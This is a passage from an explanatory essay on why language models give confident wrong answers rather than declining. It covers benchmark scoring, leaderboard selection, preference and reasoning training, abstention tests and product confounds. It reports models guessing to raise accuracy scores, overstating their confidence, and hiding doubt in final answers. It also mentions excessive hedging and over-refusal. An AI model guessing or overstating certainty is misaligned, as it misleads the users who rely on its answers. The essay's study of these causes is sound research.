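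Ravikumar describes these four tests as the ones that dominate leaderboards, but they date from 2019 to 2021. The Intelligence Index, published by Artificial Analysis, is a more current example. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists the nine tests in version 5.0, which include none of the four. Most of the weight goes to coding, office work and scientific tasks, which have no obvious equivalent to saying "I don't know".

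The parts of the index that ask questions differ in how they treat declining to answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions, makes up 10% of the index. A language model checks whether each answer matches the correct one, so declining presumably earns zero, the same as a mistake. AA-Omniscience makes up another 15%, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. Developers therefore get some credit in this highly visible ranking for models that decline rather than guess.

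In the invented example, model B declined far less often than model A, and its accuracy was 15 percentage points higher. On the AA-Omniscience part of the index, A would earn 7.75 of the 15 points and B about 6.1. If they behaved the same way on HLE-Diamond, B would gain 1.5 points on A, and the two would be almost level. One more accuracy-only test with the same weight would put B ahead. This illustrates OpenAI's complaint that a good hallucination test has little effect when most other tests reward guessing.

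The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has also come to give accuracy more weight relative to hallucination rate. In version 4, accuracy and hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience each counted for 6.25% of the index, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

SimpleQA, which supplied OpenAI's main example, has a separate grade for questions that a model doesn't attempt, but anyone who wants a single number can still quote the model's accuracy. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. That description doesn't specify how many extra errors a developer should accept for one more right answer.

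Some multiple-choice exams for people discourage guessing with negative marking. A wrong answer to a question with n options loses 1/(n − 1) points. With four options the penalty is one third of a point, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 25%. A blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so it earns nothing on average. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied this scoring to 31 models on questions from three benchmarks and told the models about the penalty. The ranking under this scoring was close to the ranking by accuracy. Strong GPT-5 models rarely declined to answer.

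A 25% threshold is low, and a model that can rule out even one of the four options should answer, so this result is weak evidence that the models guess out of habit regardless of instructions. The models generally declined rarely on the two easier benchmarks and more often on SuperGPQA, the hardest, so their decisions to decline partly reflected how difficult they found the questions. Mild negative marking on multiple-choice questions is a weak test of whether a model will hold back. A penalty changes the ranking a great deal on SimpleQA, where a blind guess is almost always wrong and models differ enormously in how often they decline.

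### From scores to behaviour

This arithmetic doesn't show that leaderboards made models guess. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, for instance, the systems received only the questions, and the researchers applied the penalty afterwards. A score applied that way can only affect later models, through what developers do with it.

Developers could respond by rewarding correct answers to similar questions during training (covered under the next explanation), by keeping only the training methods that raise benchmark scores, or by training several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. The last approach would favor guessing even if nobody wanted a model that guesses. If a team has five versions that know the same things but differ in how readily they answer, the most accurate will usually be the one that guesses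 most, and the team may never check how many errors it makes.

The best evidence that developers select models this way comes from Chatbot Arena, a different kind of leaderboard that shows people two anonymous responses to their prompt and asks which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers also trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. As its share rose from 0% to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

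So leaderboards can influence which version a company releases, and training on the right data can raise a score quickly. But Arena scores are based on users' votes, not accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether models selected for accuracy decline to answer less often. No experiment appears to have tested that directly, for example by selecting some versions of one model on accuracy and others on a score that penalizes wrong answers, then comparing how often they decline.

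Without such an experiment, it helps to compare models that behaved differently under about the same pressure from leaderboards, such as OpenAI's small models. The figures for the two older models come from the 2024 results that Ravikumar rescored.

| Model, oldest first | Right on SimpleQA | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% |
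| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The share of declined questions rose, fell sharply and rose again in a little over a year. Accuracy-based benchmarks were dominant throughout, so they can't explain these swings by themselves. OpenAI suggested in 2024 that the o1 models might use their reasoning to recognize when they didn't know an answer, but o4-mini, which also reasons, almost never declined. Twice in this series, OpenAI released a model that was slightly less accurate than its predecessor but made far fewer errors, so the company can't have cared only about accuracy on this test.

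Hallucination rates also differ between companies at any one time. When version 4 of the Intelligence Index came out, VentureBeat reported rates of 88% and 85% for two Google models, 58% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51% for GPT-5.1. All three companies were competing on much the same public benchmarks, so they must have trained their models differently or weighted the same scores differently.

This evidence is compatible with OpenAI's view that scoring is one reason hallucinations persist, since some developers may sometimes resist a steady pressure to guess. But it counts against a stronger claim that Ravikumar considers, that reliability can't improve until the main benchmarks change. Ravikumar says the strongest objection to this claim is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all used later training to improve how their models decline to answer, without any such change. Ravikumar replies that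 this training reduces the problem mainly where a model already recognizes its uncertainty, and conjectures that confident errors will remain.

The incentive also accounts for guessing in general better than it accounts for stronger models declining less often, since without a penalty guessing raises the scores of weak and strong models alike. Stronger models may decline less because their guesses are more often right. If a weak model's guesses are right 5% of the time and a strong model's 30%, guessing on 100 doubtful questions adds 5 correct answers for the weak model and 30 for the strong one, so a developer comparing versions has much more to gain from the strong model's guesses. But a stronger model should answer more questions even under a strict penalty, because it will be confident enough on more of them. A drop in how often models decline is a sign of bad incentives only if confidence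 in most of the extra answers is below a sensible threshold, as seems to have been the case with o4-mini.

Other critics agree that incentives matter but think OpenAI has identified the wrong one. Wei Xing argues in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that users would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. Xing works on an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engage less with the display when it flags uncertain readings, even if the confident readings turn out to be inaccurate. Estimating uncertainty is also expensive for a free service with millions of users, because the model may have to produce and compare several answers. Xing expects companies to pay for this in finance, medicine or logistics, where an error costs more than the extra computation.

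If Xing is right, new scoring rules would do little for consumer chatbots, because companies would still have a commercial reason to release models that always answer. But the air-quality display is weak evidence for how people would treat a chatbot, and the 30% figure assumes a model that declines very often. Xing also predicts that hallucinations will persist until business incentives change. Velldal, a researcher interviewed for Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, thinks the situation has already improved over the past year, mainly because models now use web searches and other tools. That improvement did not require a change in the benchmarks or in what users want.

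## The view that training removes hedging

A rival explanation for confident errors is that the training after pretraining removes models' tendency to hedge or decline to answer, and would do so even if no leaderboard ranked the finished models.

This explanation has two versions, which rest on separate evidence. One is about preference training, in which people compare responses and may mark them down for expressing doubt. The other is about reasoning training, in which a program checks final answers and gives no credit for "this cannot be answered".

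### Preference training

Once people have picked the better of two responses, developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict such choices by giving each response a score. In the standard method, which Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, describe, the training fits the scores so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

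Finally, the developers train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. If people reject hedged responses slightly more often than others, the reward model will score hedges lower and the chatbot will learn to leave them out without anyone asking it to.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for evidence of each step. (This Zhou is not the Zhou of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM study.) They examined four datasets of compared responses used to train an openly available reward model. Hedges such as "maybe" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So the people comparing responses preferred plain answers to both hedged answers and ones that expressed certainty.

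But readers treat a plain answer as a confident one, so a chatbot that merely drops its hedges will sound confident. In a game about obscure capital cities, 25 participants saw only the opening words of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty. After a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

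The reward model penalized hedges far more heavily than people had. On questions about capitals, it gave plain wording an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86. Under the formula above, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording implies that people would prefer the plain version more than 99% of the time, but in the datasets they preferred hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough because the test responses were so short that a hedge made up much of the text, but the reward model seems to have greatly exaggerated people's mild dislike of hedging.

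People may also have good reason to reject hedged responses. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers that expressed certainty were right 53%. People who mark down hedged text may therefore be reacting to wrong answers rather than to the hedging.

Leng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing identical responses. They added a confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and a score from 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even when people had originally rejected the response. Quality can't explain this, since only the scores differed. But the models' training data rarely include such scores, so the bias is probably a by-product of training and not something people chose.

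The chatbots also became more confident after preference training. On common-sense questions, they gave a wide range of confidence scores before it and mostly scores near the top of the scale afterward. Leng and colleagues then adjusted a reward model to favor low confidence on rejected responses, and used it to train Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. On school mathematics, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.44 points smaller than with ordinary preference training, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher. A control run with the same prompts and the original reward model was less well calibrated. This is strong evidence that the reward model causes at least some of the overconfidence.

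The best-known example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared the probability that GPT-4 gave to options A, B, C and D on some MMLU questions with how often those options were right. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but its calibration was significantly worse after later training. That training made little difference to GPT-4's exam results, so the model had not lost knowledge. It also did much better on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. But OpenAI compared only the models from before and after the later training, so the results don't show which part of that training worsened calibration.

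Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple tested the same idea on far more models, and on questions without answer options, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They put each question to a model 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers are some version of "Paris", the model is 70% confident in Paris. Across more than 650 experiments on mathematics, trivia and SimpleQA, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the chat versions were overconfident.

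They also have a theory of why. Pretraining penalizes a model according to how little probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If the model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, it could reduce its penalty by being less confident, so training tends to close the gap. The same holds for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample responses. Preference training has no such correction built in. Results from three versions of Mistral 7B, a small model, fit the theory. The pretrained version and the one with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that had also undergone direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that learns from people's choices without a separate reward model.

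None of this explains well why stronger chatbots would decline to answer less often than weaker ones. Among the pretrained models that answered directly, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. A more capable chatbot can also be better calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 assigned a probability of about 96% to its answer to a medical exam question, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence. Preference training could explain the drop in declined questions from one generation to the next only if later models had more of it, or if their reward models penalized doubt more heavily.

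Preference training does not necessarily reduce hedging. OpenAI warned that it can leave a model "excessively hedging" on harmless requests, and attributed such faults to vague instructions given to the people comparing responses. How a model learns to express doubt depends on what developers tell those people to value.

### Reasoning training

In the usual form of reasoning training, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes it, a program, rather than a human judging by preference, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this gives models an incentive to guess when they are uncertain. A guess with any chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than admitting uncertainty and giving no answer. The same is true on an accuracy leaderboard, but in training the score directly changes the model.

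A common algorithm called GRPO shows how. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm makes each attempt more or less likely in future according to

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model attempts a hard problem eight times. One guess happens to be right, five are wrong, and two attempts end in "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the lucky guess scores +2.65 and each of the other seven attempts scores −0.38. The algorithm therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. If no attempt is right, all eight get the same reward, so even on problems the model never solves, the algorithm doesn't favor "I don't know" over a wrong answer.

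In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems and tested it on a 2024 competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but by less, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They argue that this follows from the reward, because the best strategy puts all of the model's probability on a single correct solution. Spreading the probability over several correct solutions would earn just as much, but the reward gives a model no reason to keep any of it on "I don't know".

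*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) at Meta, is the largest test of how models respond to questions that have no definite answer. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Sixteen were chosen from a shortlist of 82 existing datasets, and the other four are added sets of mathematics and science questions. The questions fall into six groups.

| Kind of question | Why a definite answer is wrong |
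|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established the answer |
| False premise | The question rests on a mistake |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person's views or experience |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a necessary detail |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user wants to know |

One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating its weight. For three of the added sets, the researchers took ordinary test questions and deleted the information before the final question.

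The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Caveats and expressions of uncertainty count as abstention, along with "I don't know", so the scores cover hedging as well as declining to answer. A small language model graded the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked.

The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions, and no model was consistently best. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had about the same average score, which counts against the idea that size in itself makes models answer questions they shouldn't. Larger models didn't get better at abstaining either. More accurate models abstained more on mathematics problems with missing information,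 but less on questions about events after their training.

Reasoning training reduced abstention in a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from. The drop appeared even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models excel, and the models often invented the missing information. Some of their doubt was lost in the final answers, which contained fewer expressions of uncertainty than their written reasoning.

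Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions. It abstained about as often as before on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. The distilled DeepSeek model showed the same trend, but results were mixed for o1, the only leading commercial model in this part of the study.

Developers trained both reasoning models behind the 24% figure to imitate worked solutions from other reasoning models, and did not use reinforcement learning on them directly. The comparison therefore shows that a habit of always answering can pass from one model to another by imitation, but it is less direct evidence about the right-or-wrong reward.

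More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention tended to improve during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell after reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. The main exception was for questions with missing background. Abstention on these dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the training examples included few of them.

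In the Tülu models, preference training made appropriate abstention more common, while reasoning training made it less common. The increase from preference training doesn't necessarily contradict the findings about reward models. People may dislike a vague "maybe" but still prefer a response that points out a false premise, so preference training could teach a model to object to flawed questions while making it overconfident when it answers sound ones.

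In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four small models, three from Alibaba's Qwen family and one Llama, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, two mathematical and one factual, with prompts that told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On all three sets, all four models declined less often after training. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the questions in one of the mathematical sets before training and 8% after.

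Before reasoning training, the models declined, on average, somewhere between 0 and 20% of the unanswerable questions. The training removed those few refusals, but it can't have caused most of the unfounded answers, because the models were already giving them.

A newer study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), broadly agrees. It compared six reasoning models with their ordinary chat versions. The chat versions were better at declining unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, although that result came from only four of the six pairs. In the reasoning versions, the balance shifted towards answering. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, so they didn't stop sooner when information was missing.

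### What PersonQA adds

All these tests use questions that nobody could answer definitively. The confident errors that started this debate are mostly about facts that the model doesn't know but someone does. OpenAI's o3 is the model usually cited for such errors. Shi and colleagues cite the o3 and o4-mini system card as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models. But the card's hallucination tests cover only o1, o3 and o4-mini, which all had reasoning training, so they can't show how models without it perform.

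If the rates in the card are shares of all questions, o3 answered about 29 more PersonQA questions per hundred than o1 did, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If the two models knew about the same amount, roughly 41% of the extra answers were right. On SimpleQA, o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong, against 47% and 44% for o1. That is 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones per hundred, so only about a fifth of the extra answers were right. On both tests, the extra answers would have lowered o3's score if each error subtracted as many points as a right answer added.

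This pattern would be expected if o3 had more training with a right-or-wrong reward than o1, but OpenAI did not say that it had. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that PersonQA is an internal test and that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details about it. Willison found the jump in wrong answers interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines. The SimpleQA results support that caution, since OpenAI described the effect there as minor.

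### Reasoning or the reward

Some researchers accept most of these findings but blame the reward used in training rather than reasoning itself. If training scores "I don't know" as a failure, the model will say it less often, whatever else it learns. With a different reward, reasoning might help a model identify questions that have no answer.

Shi and colleagues tested this by replacing 10% of the training problems with versions that had no answer. On those problems, the model earned the reward only by saying "I don't know". The table shows how often each model then declined unanswerable questions.

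| Model | Mathematics, standard training | Mathematics, with 10% unanswerable | Factual, standard training | Factual, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The models still went through reasoning training, and three of the four now declined most of the questions they should have. The smallest needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. On answerable mathematics, accuracy mostly fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, and by up to 10 on one small set.

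Although the models had trained only on mathematics, they did very well on the factual questions, and Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But the study included no answerable factual questions outside mathematics and science, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every question about history or geography would have scored just as well.

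Other studies also changed the training and kept the reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* states its result in its title. Ma and colleagues rewarded correct answers and accurate statements of confidence separately. This training cut Qwen3-8B's average calibration error on mathematics from 0.435 to 0.128, with accuracy about as high as with the ordinary reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also concludes that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration and that developers have to train for it.

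In the smallest intervention, *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained a reasoning model on a single unanswerable problem. The model was trained to respond as a copy of itself did when given a two-sentence instruction to abstain. Cases where the model recognized in its reasoning that information was missing but ignored this in its final answer became almost ten times rarer. The model did not get better at detecting missing information, which suggests that earlier training had left that ability intact and affected only how the model used it.

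Results from OpenAI's small models also suggest that reasoning training doesn't have to make a model answer every question. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, almost never declined SimpleQA questions, while o1-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which had it, declined often.

Results from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a much newer model, support the same conclusion, since higher effort settings did not increase its errors on AA-Omniscience. The contrast with s1.1 is inexact because the questions in AA-Omniscience have answers, and a model may handle not knowing a fact better than it handles a question that leaves out a necessary premise.

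The developers of these commercial models haven't made public what they did differently. *Honesty over Accuracy* notes that companies don't document the reward functions they use for their leading reasoning models. OpenAI may have changed the reward, the training examples or the later preference training between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. The experiments on small open models show only that changing the reward can produce a difference as large as the one between those two models.

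## The view that measurement and product choices explain much of it

Some of the apparent loss of caution in newer models may come from how researchers calculate hallucination rates, or from what they counted as caution in early models. In finished products, it may come from decisions about search, instructions and sensitive topics that have little to do with how capable the model is. A sceptic can therefore accept most of the figures and still doubt that newer models have become worse at holding back, which is the premise of explanations that blame scoring or training.

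### A strong model with a bad score

The hallucination rate is calculated only from the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and a strong model has few of those.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong | 12 | 28 |
| Declined | 8 | 42 |
| Accuracy when answering | 80/92 = 87% | 30/58 = 52% |
| Net score | 68 | 2 |
| Hallucination rate | 12/20 = 60% | 28/70 = 40% |

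C makes fewer than half as many errors as D, yet its hallucination rate is 20 points higher. Changing the penalty for errors could put model A ahead of model B, but it can't put D ahead of C. If each error subtracts L points, C scores 80 − 12L and D scores 30 − 28L, so C is ahead whatever the penalty. Ravikumar notes that a model beats one that always declines only if its accuracy when answering is above the confidence threshold. That is true of C at any threshold below 87%, but of D only below 52%.

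The rate is also easy to misread. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 91%, but as TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explained, this did not mean that 91% of its answers were false. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 200 questions from the same benchmark, and it got about 63% right. If its hallucination rate was similar on that sample, it was wrong on roughly a third of the questions.

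Faulty questions distort the hallucination rate most for the best models. If 2 of the 100 questions had the wrong official answer, a model that knew everything would score 98 right and 2 wrong, giving it a hallucination rate of 100%.

But the hallucination rate has one advantage, since adding or removing easy questions doesn't affect it. For the current version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, and most models' net scores fell as a result. If a benchmark dropped 20 questions that both C and D had answered correctly, C's error rate would rise from 12% to 15% and D's from 28% to 35%, although neither model had changed. Their hallucination rates would stay at 60% and 40%.

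Accuracy on answered questions can mislead in the other direction, because it leaves out the questions a model declines. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, ChatGPT Astra was right on 54% of the questions it answered, the highest rate among eight models. But it also declined 63% of the questions that had a valid answer among the options.

One way to avoid the problem is to compare models with equal accuracy, since they fail on equally many questions. Two small models in *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave descriptions that matched 38.8% of the people and things they were asked about. Llama gave false descriptions of 30% and Gemma of 59%, because Llama declined far more often. Jackson and colleagues found a smaller gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4, which both had an accuracy of 39%. Their hallucination rates were 81%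 and 64% respectively, or about 49 and 39 errors per hundred questions. The denominator is the same within each pair, so these gaps reflect real differences in behaviour.

The choice of denominator also cannot explain results calculated as shares of all questions. On this measure, OpenAI's o3 gave more wrong answers than o1 on PersonQA, and the paid search tools in the Tow Center's study had higher error rates than the free ones. The argument is strongest against rankings by hallucination rate, but it does not undermine most of the evidence from before-and-after comparisons.

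C's hallucination rate may still matter, even though C makes fewer errors. About one in eight of C's answers is wrong, compared with almost half of D's, so D's users have more reason to check. If nobody checks C's answers, all 12 errors get through, and D's users would have to catch more than 16 of its 28 errors to end up with fewer. They may not catch that many, since people in Zhou and colleagues' survey often accepted wrong answers to questions they could see were hard.

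The questions C gets wrong are probably harder than most of those D gets wrong, and so harder for a user to check. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that honest signals of doubt become more important as models improve, because people find sophisticated output harder to verify. They also argue that models have become more factual mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. If so, a user of C will meet fewer errors but get no better warning of them. This supports having C decline more often, but gives users little reason to choose D.

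### What early models did instead of answering

Zhou and colleagues' "avoidant" category includes text that doesn't respond to the question at all, which raw models often produced. Two invented models, again with 100 questions each, illustrate how much this could matter.

| | Raw model | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 43 |
| Wrong | 30 | 45 |
| Text that is no answer | 45 | 2 |
| Says it doesn't know | 5 | 10 |
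| Wrong answers as a share of failures | 38% | 79% |
| Admissions of ignorance as a share of failures | 6% | 18% |

The chat version's ratio of wrong answers to all failures, the measure the researchers use, is about twice the raw model's. But it also responds that it doesn't know twice as often, and on nearly three times as large a share of the questions it fails. The ratio rose mainly because the chat version produces less nonsense, which the totals for right, wrong and avoidant answers don't separate from caution.

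In the real data, models deliberately declined to answer more often, but the increase was uneven and too small to offset the overall drop in avoidance. Users also lost a warning when plausible errors replaced nonsense, even where the model became no less honest. Someone who asks for a sum and gets back a different addition problem knows that the model has failed, but they may enter a plausible wrong total into a spreadsheet.

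This reinterpretation applies only to comparisons with raw models. It can't explain the differences between o1 and o3 or between free and paid search tools, because all of those were trained in how to respond to people.

How often newer models decline to answer also depends partly on the wording of the test. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* reports that when "Unknown" was an option, two models chose it for 42% and 69% of the questions in one set of logic problems, but for under 3% of the questions in MMLU. AA-Omniscience instructs models to answer only if they are confident and states that declining is better than a wrong answer. Few people give a chatbot that instruction, so the same models may decline less in ordinary use. Comparisons between models that get the same instruction are still fair, but a model could score better by following the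 instruction more closely, without being any better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

### Choosing how often a product answers

Zhou and colleagues suggest that their results may reflect developers' aim of building models that do well on benchmarks and look diligent. They criticize the goal of building models that are "never evasive".

A company has an obvious reason to choose a product that answers even when it is unsure. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and declines to answer when its confidence is low. To reduce its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. That share depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the simulation used a level typical of published results. Yona and colleagues say that companies are often unwilling to accept this loss.

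*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use chatbots, found that the most common frustrations were hallucination (22.4%) and content filtering (15.3%), and it describes a trade-off between the two. But content filtering mostly means refusals on policy grounds, so the survey is poor evidence that people dislike hearing "I don't know".

### What else changes when a customer pays

The Tow Center compared whole products, so the free and paid tools it tested may have differed in their policies on sensitive topics as well as in their models, search systems and instructions. If a company applied its ban on election questions only to the free tier, for example, the paid tier would decline less and probably make more errors, even if both tiers used the same model.

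Medical studies comparing free and paid chatbots also have trouble isolating the effect of price. *Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query* found that paid chatbots gave better information about a rare autoimmune disease, with a median quality score of 42, compared with 33 for free ones. But the paid group included Grok 3 and Perplexity Pro, while the free group included Copilot and DeepSeek, so the comparison was partly between companies. *Performance of large language models on sleep medicine certification examination* compared tiers within companies, but its free version of ChatGPT was GPT-3.5 (84.8% correct) and its premium version was GPT-4o (93.4%), so the price difference was mostly a difference between models. The paid chatbots did better in both studies, so the Tow Center's finding can't be a general effect of price.

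Researchers sometimes can't tell which model they are testing. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of free chatbots, had limited ability to record which model each product used.

The parts of a product around the model can affect accuracy about as much as the model itself. Wang and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the chat page and through the API, which programmers use to reach a model directly. They turned off web search, or told the model not to use it, and asked every question five times. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on the chat page. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. On the AA-Omniscience questions, Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode got 63% right through the API and 53% on the chat page.

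To find the cause, the researchers added publicly circulating copies of the companies' hidden instructions to the API questions. This barely narrowed the gap, whose average size, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness settings didn't significantly affect accuracy. The chat page may have used a different version of the model, but outsiders can't check this. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the lost right answers became errors or declined questions. It also used only one subscription tier per company.

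Other behaviour can differ far more between the chat product and the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the API. For ChatGPT-5 the differences were much smaller, and the chat product behaved worse. A product can therefore be more or less cautious than the model inside it.

Search is the one factor researchers have isolated fairly well. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* tested nine models with and without a search tool, on answerable and unanswerable questions. Adding search alone produced the pattern the Tow Center reported. Average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while appropriate abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

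Much of the fall, however, comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Across the other eight, abstention fell by only about 2.5 points, and for Kimi-K2 it rose slightly. More reasoning effort also had little effect on o4-mini, which abstained 46.6% of the time at the low setting and 45.4% at the high one. Models abstained more when the search results indicated that the question had no answer. Adding search therefore seems a weak explanation for a big drop in how often larger models decline to answer. Search could matter more for recent news, as NewsGuard's explanation suggests.

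The Tow Center's comparison is still useful to someone deciding whether to pay for Perplexity Pro, because they can't buy the model without its search system and instructions and so need to know how the whole product performs. The confounding is a serious problem only if the comparison is used to show that greater capability made the paid tools less cautious. Such a result goes out of date quickly, though. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) warns that companies can update a model's weights, search index or safety filters without changing its name.

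### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out why two tiers differ, researchers would have to change one part at a time. Two versions each of the model, the search system, the instructions and the content policy make 16 combinations. Researchers would test each combination on the same questions several times, at the same reasoning effort. Graders who did not know which combination produced a response would sort it as right, wrong, declined for lack of knowledge or refused on policy grounds, and would record hedging separately.

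| Factor | What changes | What outsiders can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The free tier's model or the paid tier's | Use both through the API, if the company offers them there |
| Search | Either tier's search system | Give both models the same fixed set of documents |
| Instructions | Either tier's hidden instructions | Try circulating copies, which may be incomplete or outdated |
| Content policy | Either tier's filters and rules | Compare similar questions on political and neutral topics |

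If the rate of declining fell from 40% to 15% whenever the paid model replaced the free one, and hardly moved when anything else changed, the model would be the cause. The effect might also depend on a combination of changes, for example if the paid model declined less only when it could search. Testing all 16 combinations would reveal such an effect, which changing each part once would miss.

A better model would still decline less often simply because it knows more. To control for this, researchers could ask each model every question twice, first requiring an answer and then allowing it to decline. Among the questions that both models got wrong when required to answer, they would compare how many each model declined when allowed to. Because both models would face the same set of unknown questions, this would also remove the denominator problem that made C look worse than D.

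The effect of paying needs a separate test, in case a company treats paying accounts differently without disclosing it. Outside researchers could run this test today by giving a paid subscription to a random half of a set of new accounts, selecting the same named model on all of them where the company allows it, and comparing the responses. Testing all 16 combinations would need the company's cooperation, because only the company can swap the hidden parts.

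## Whether declining falls as capability rises

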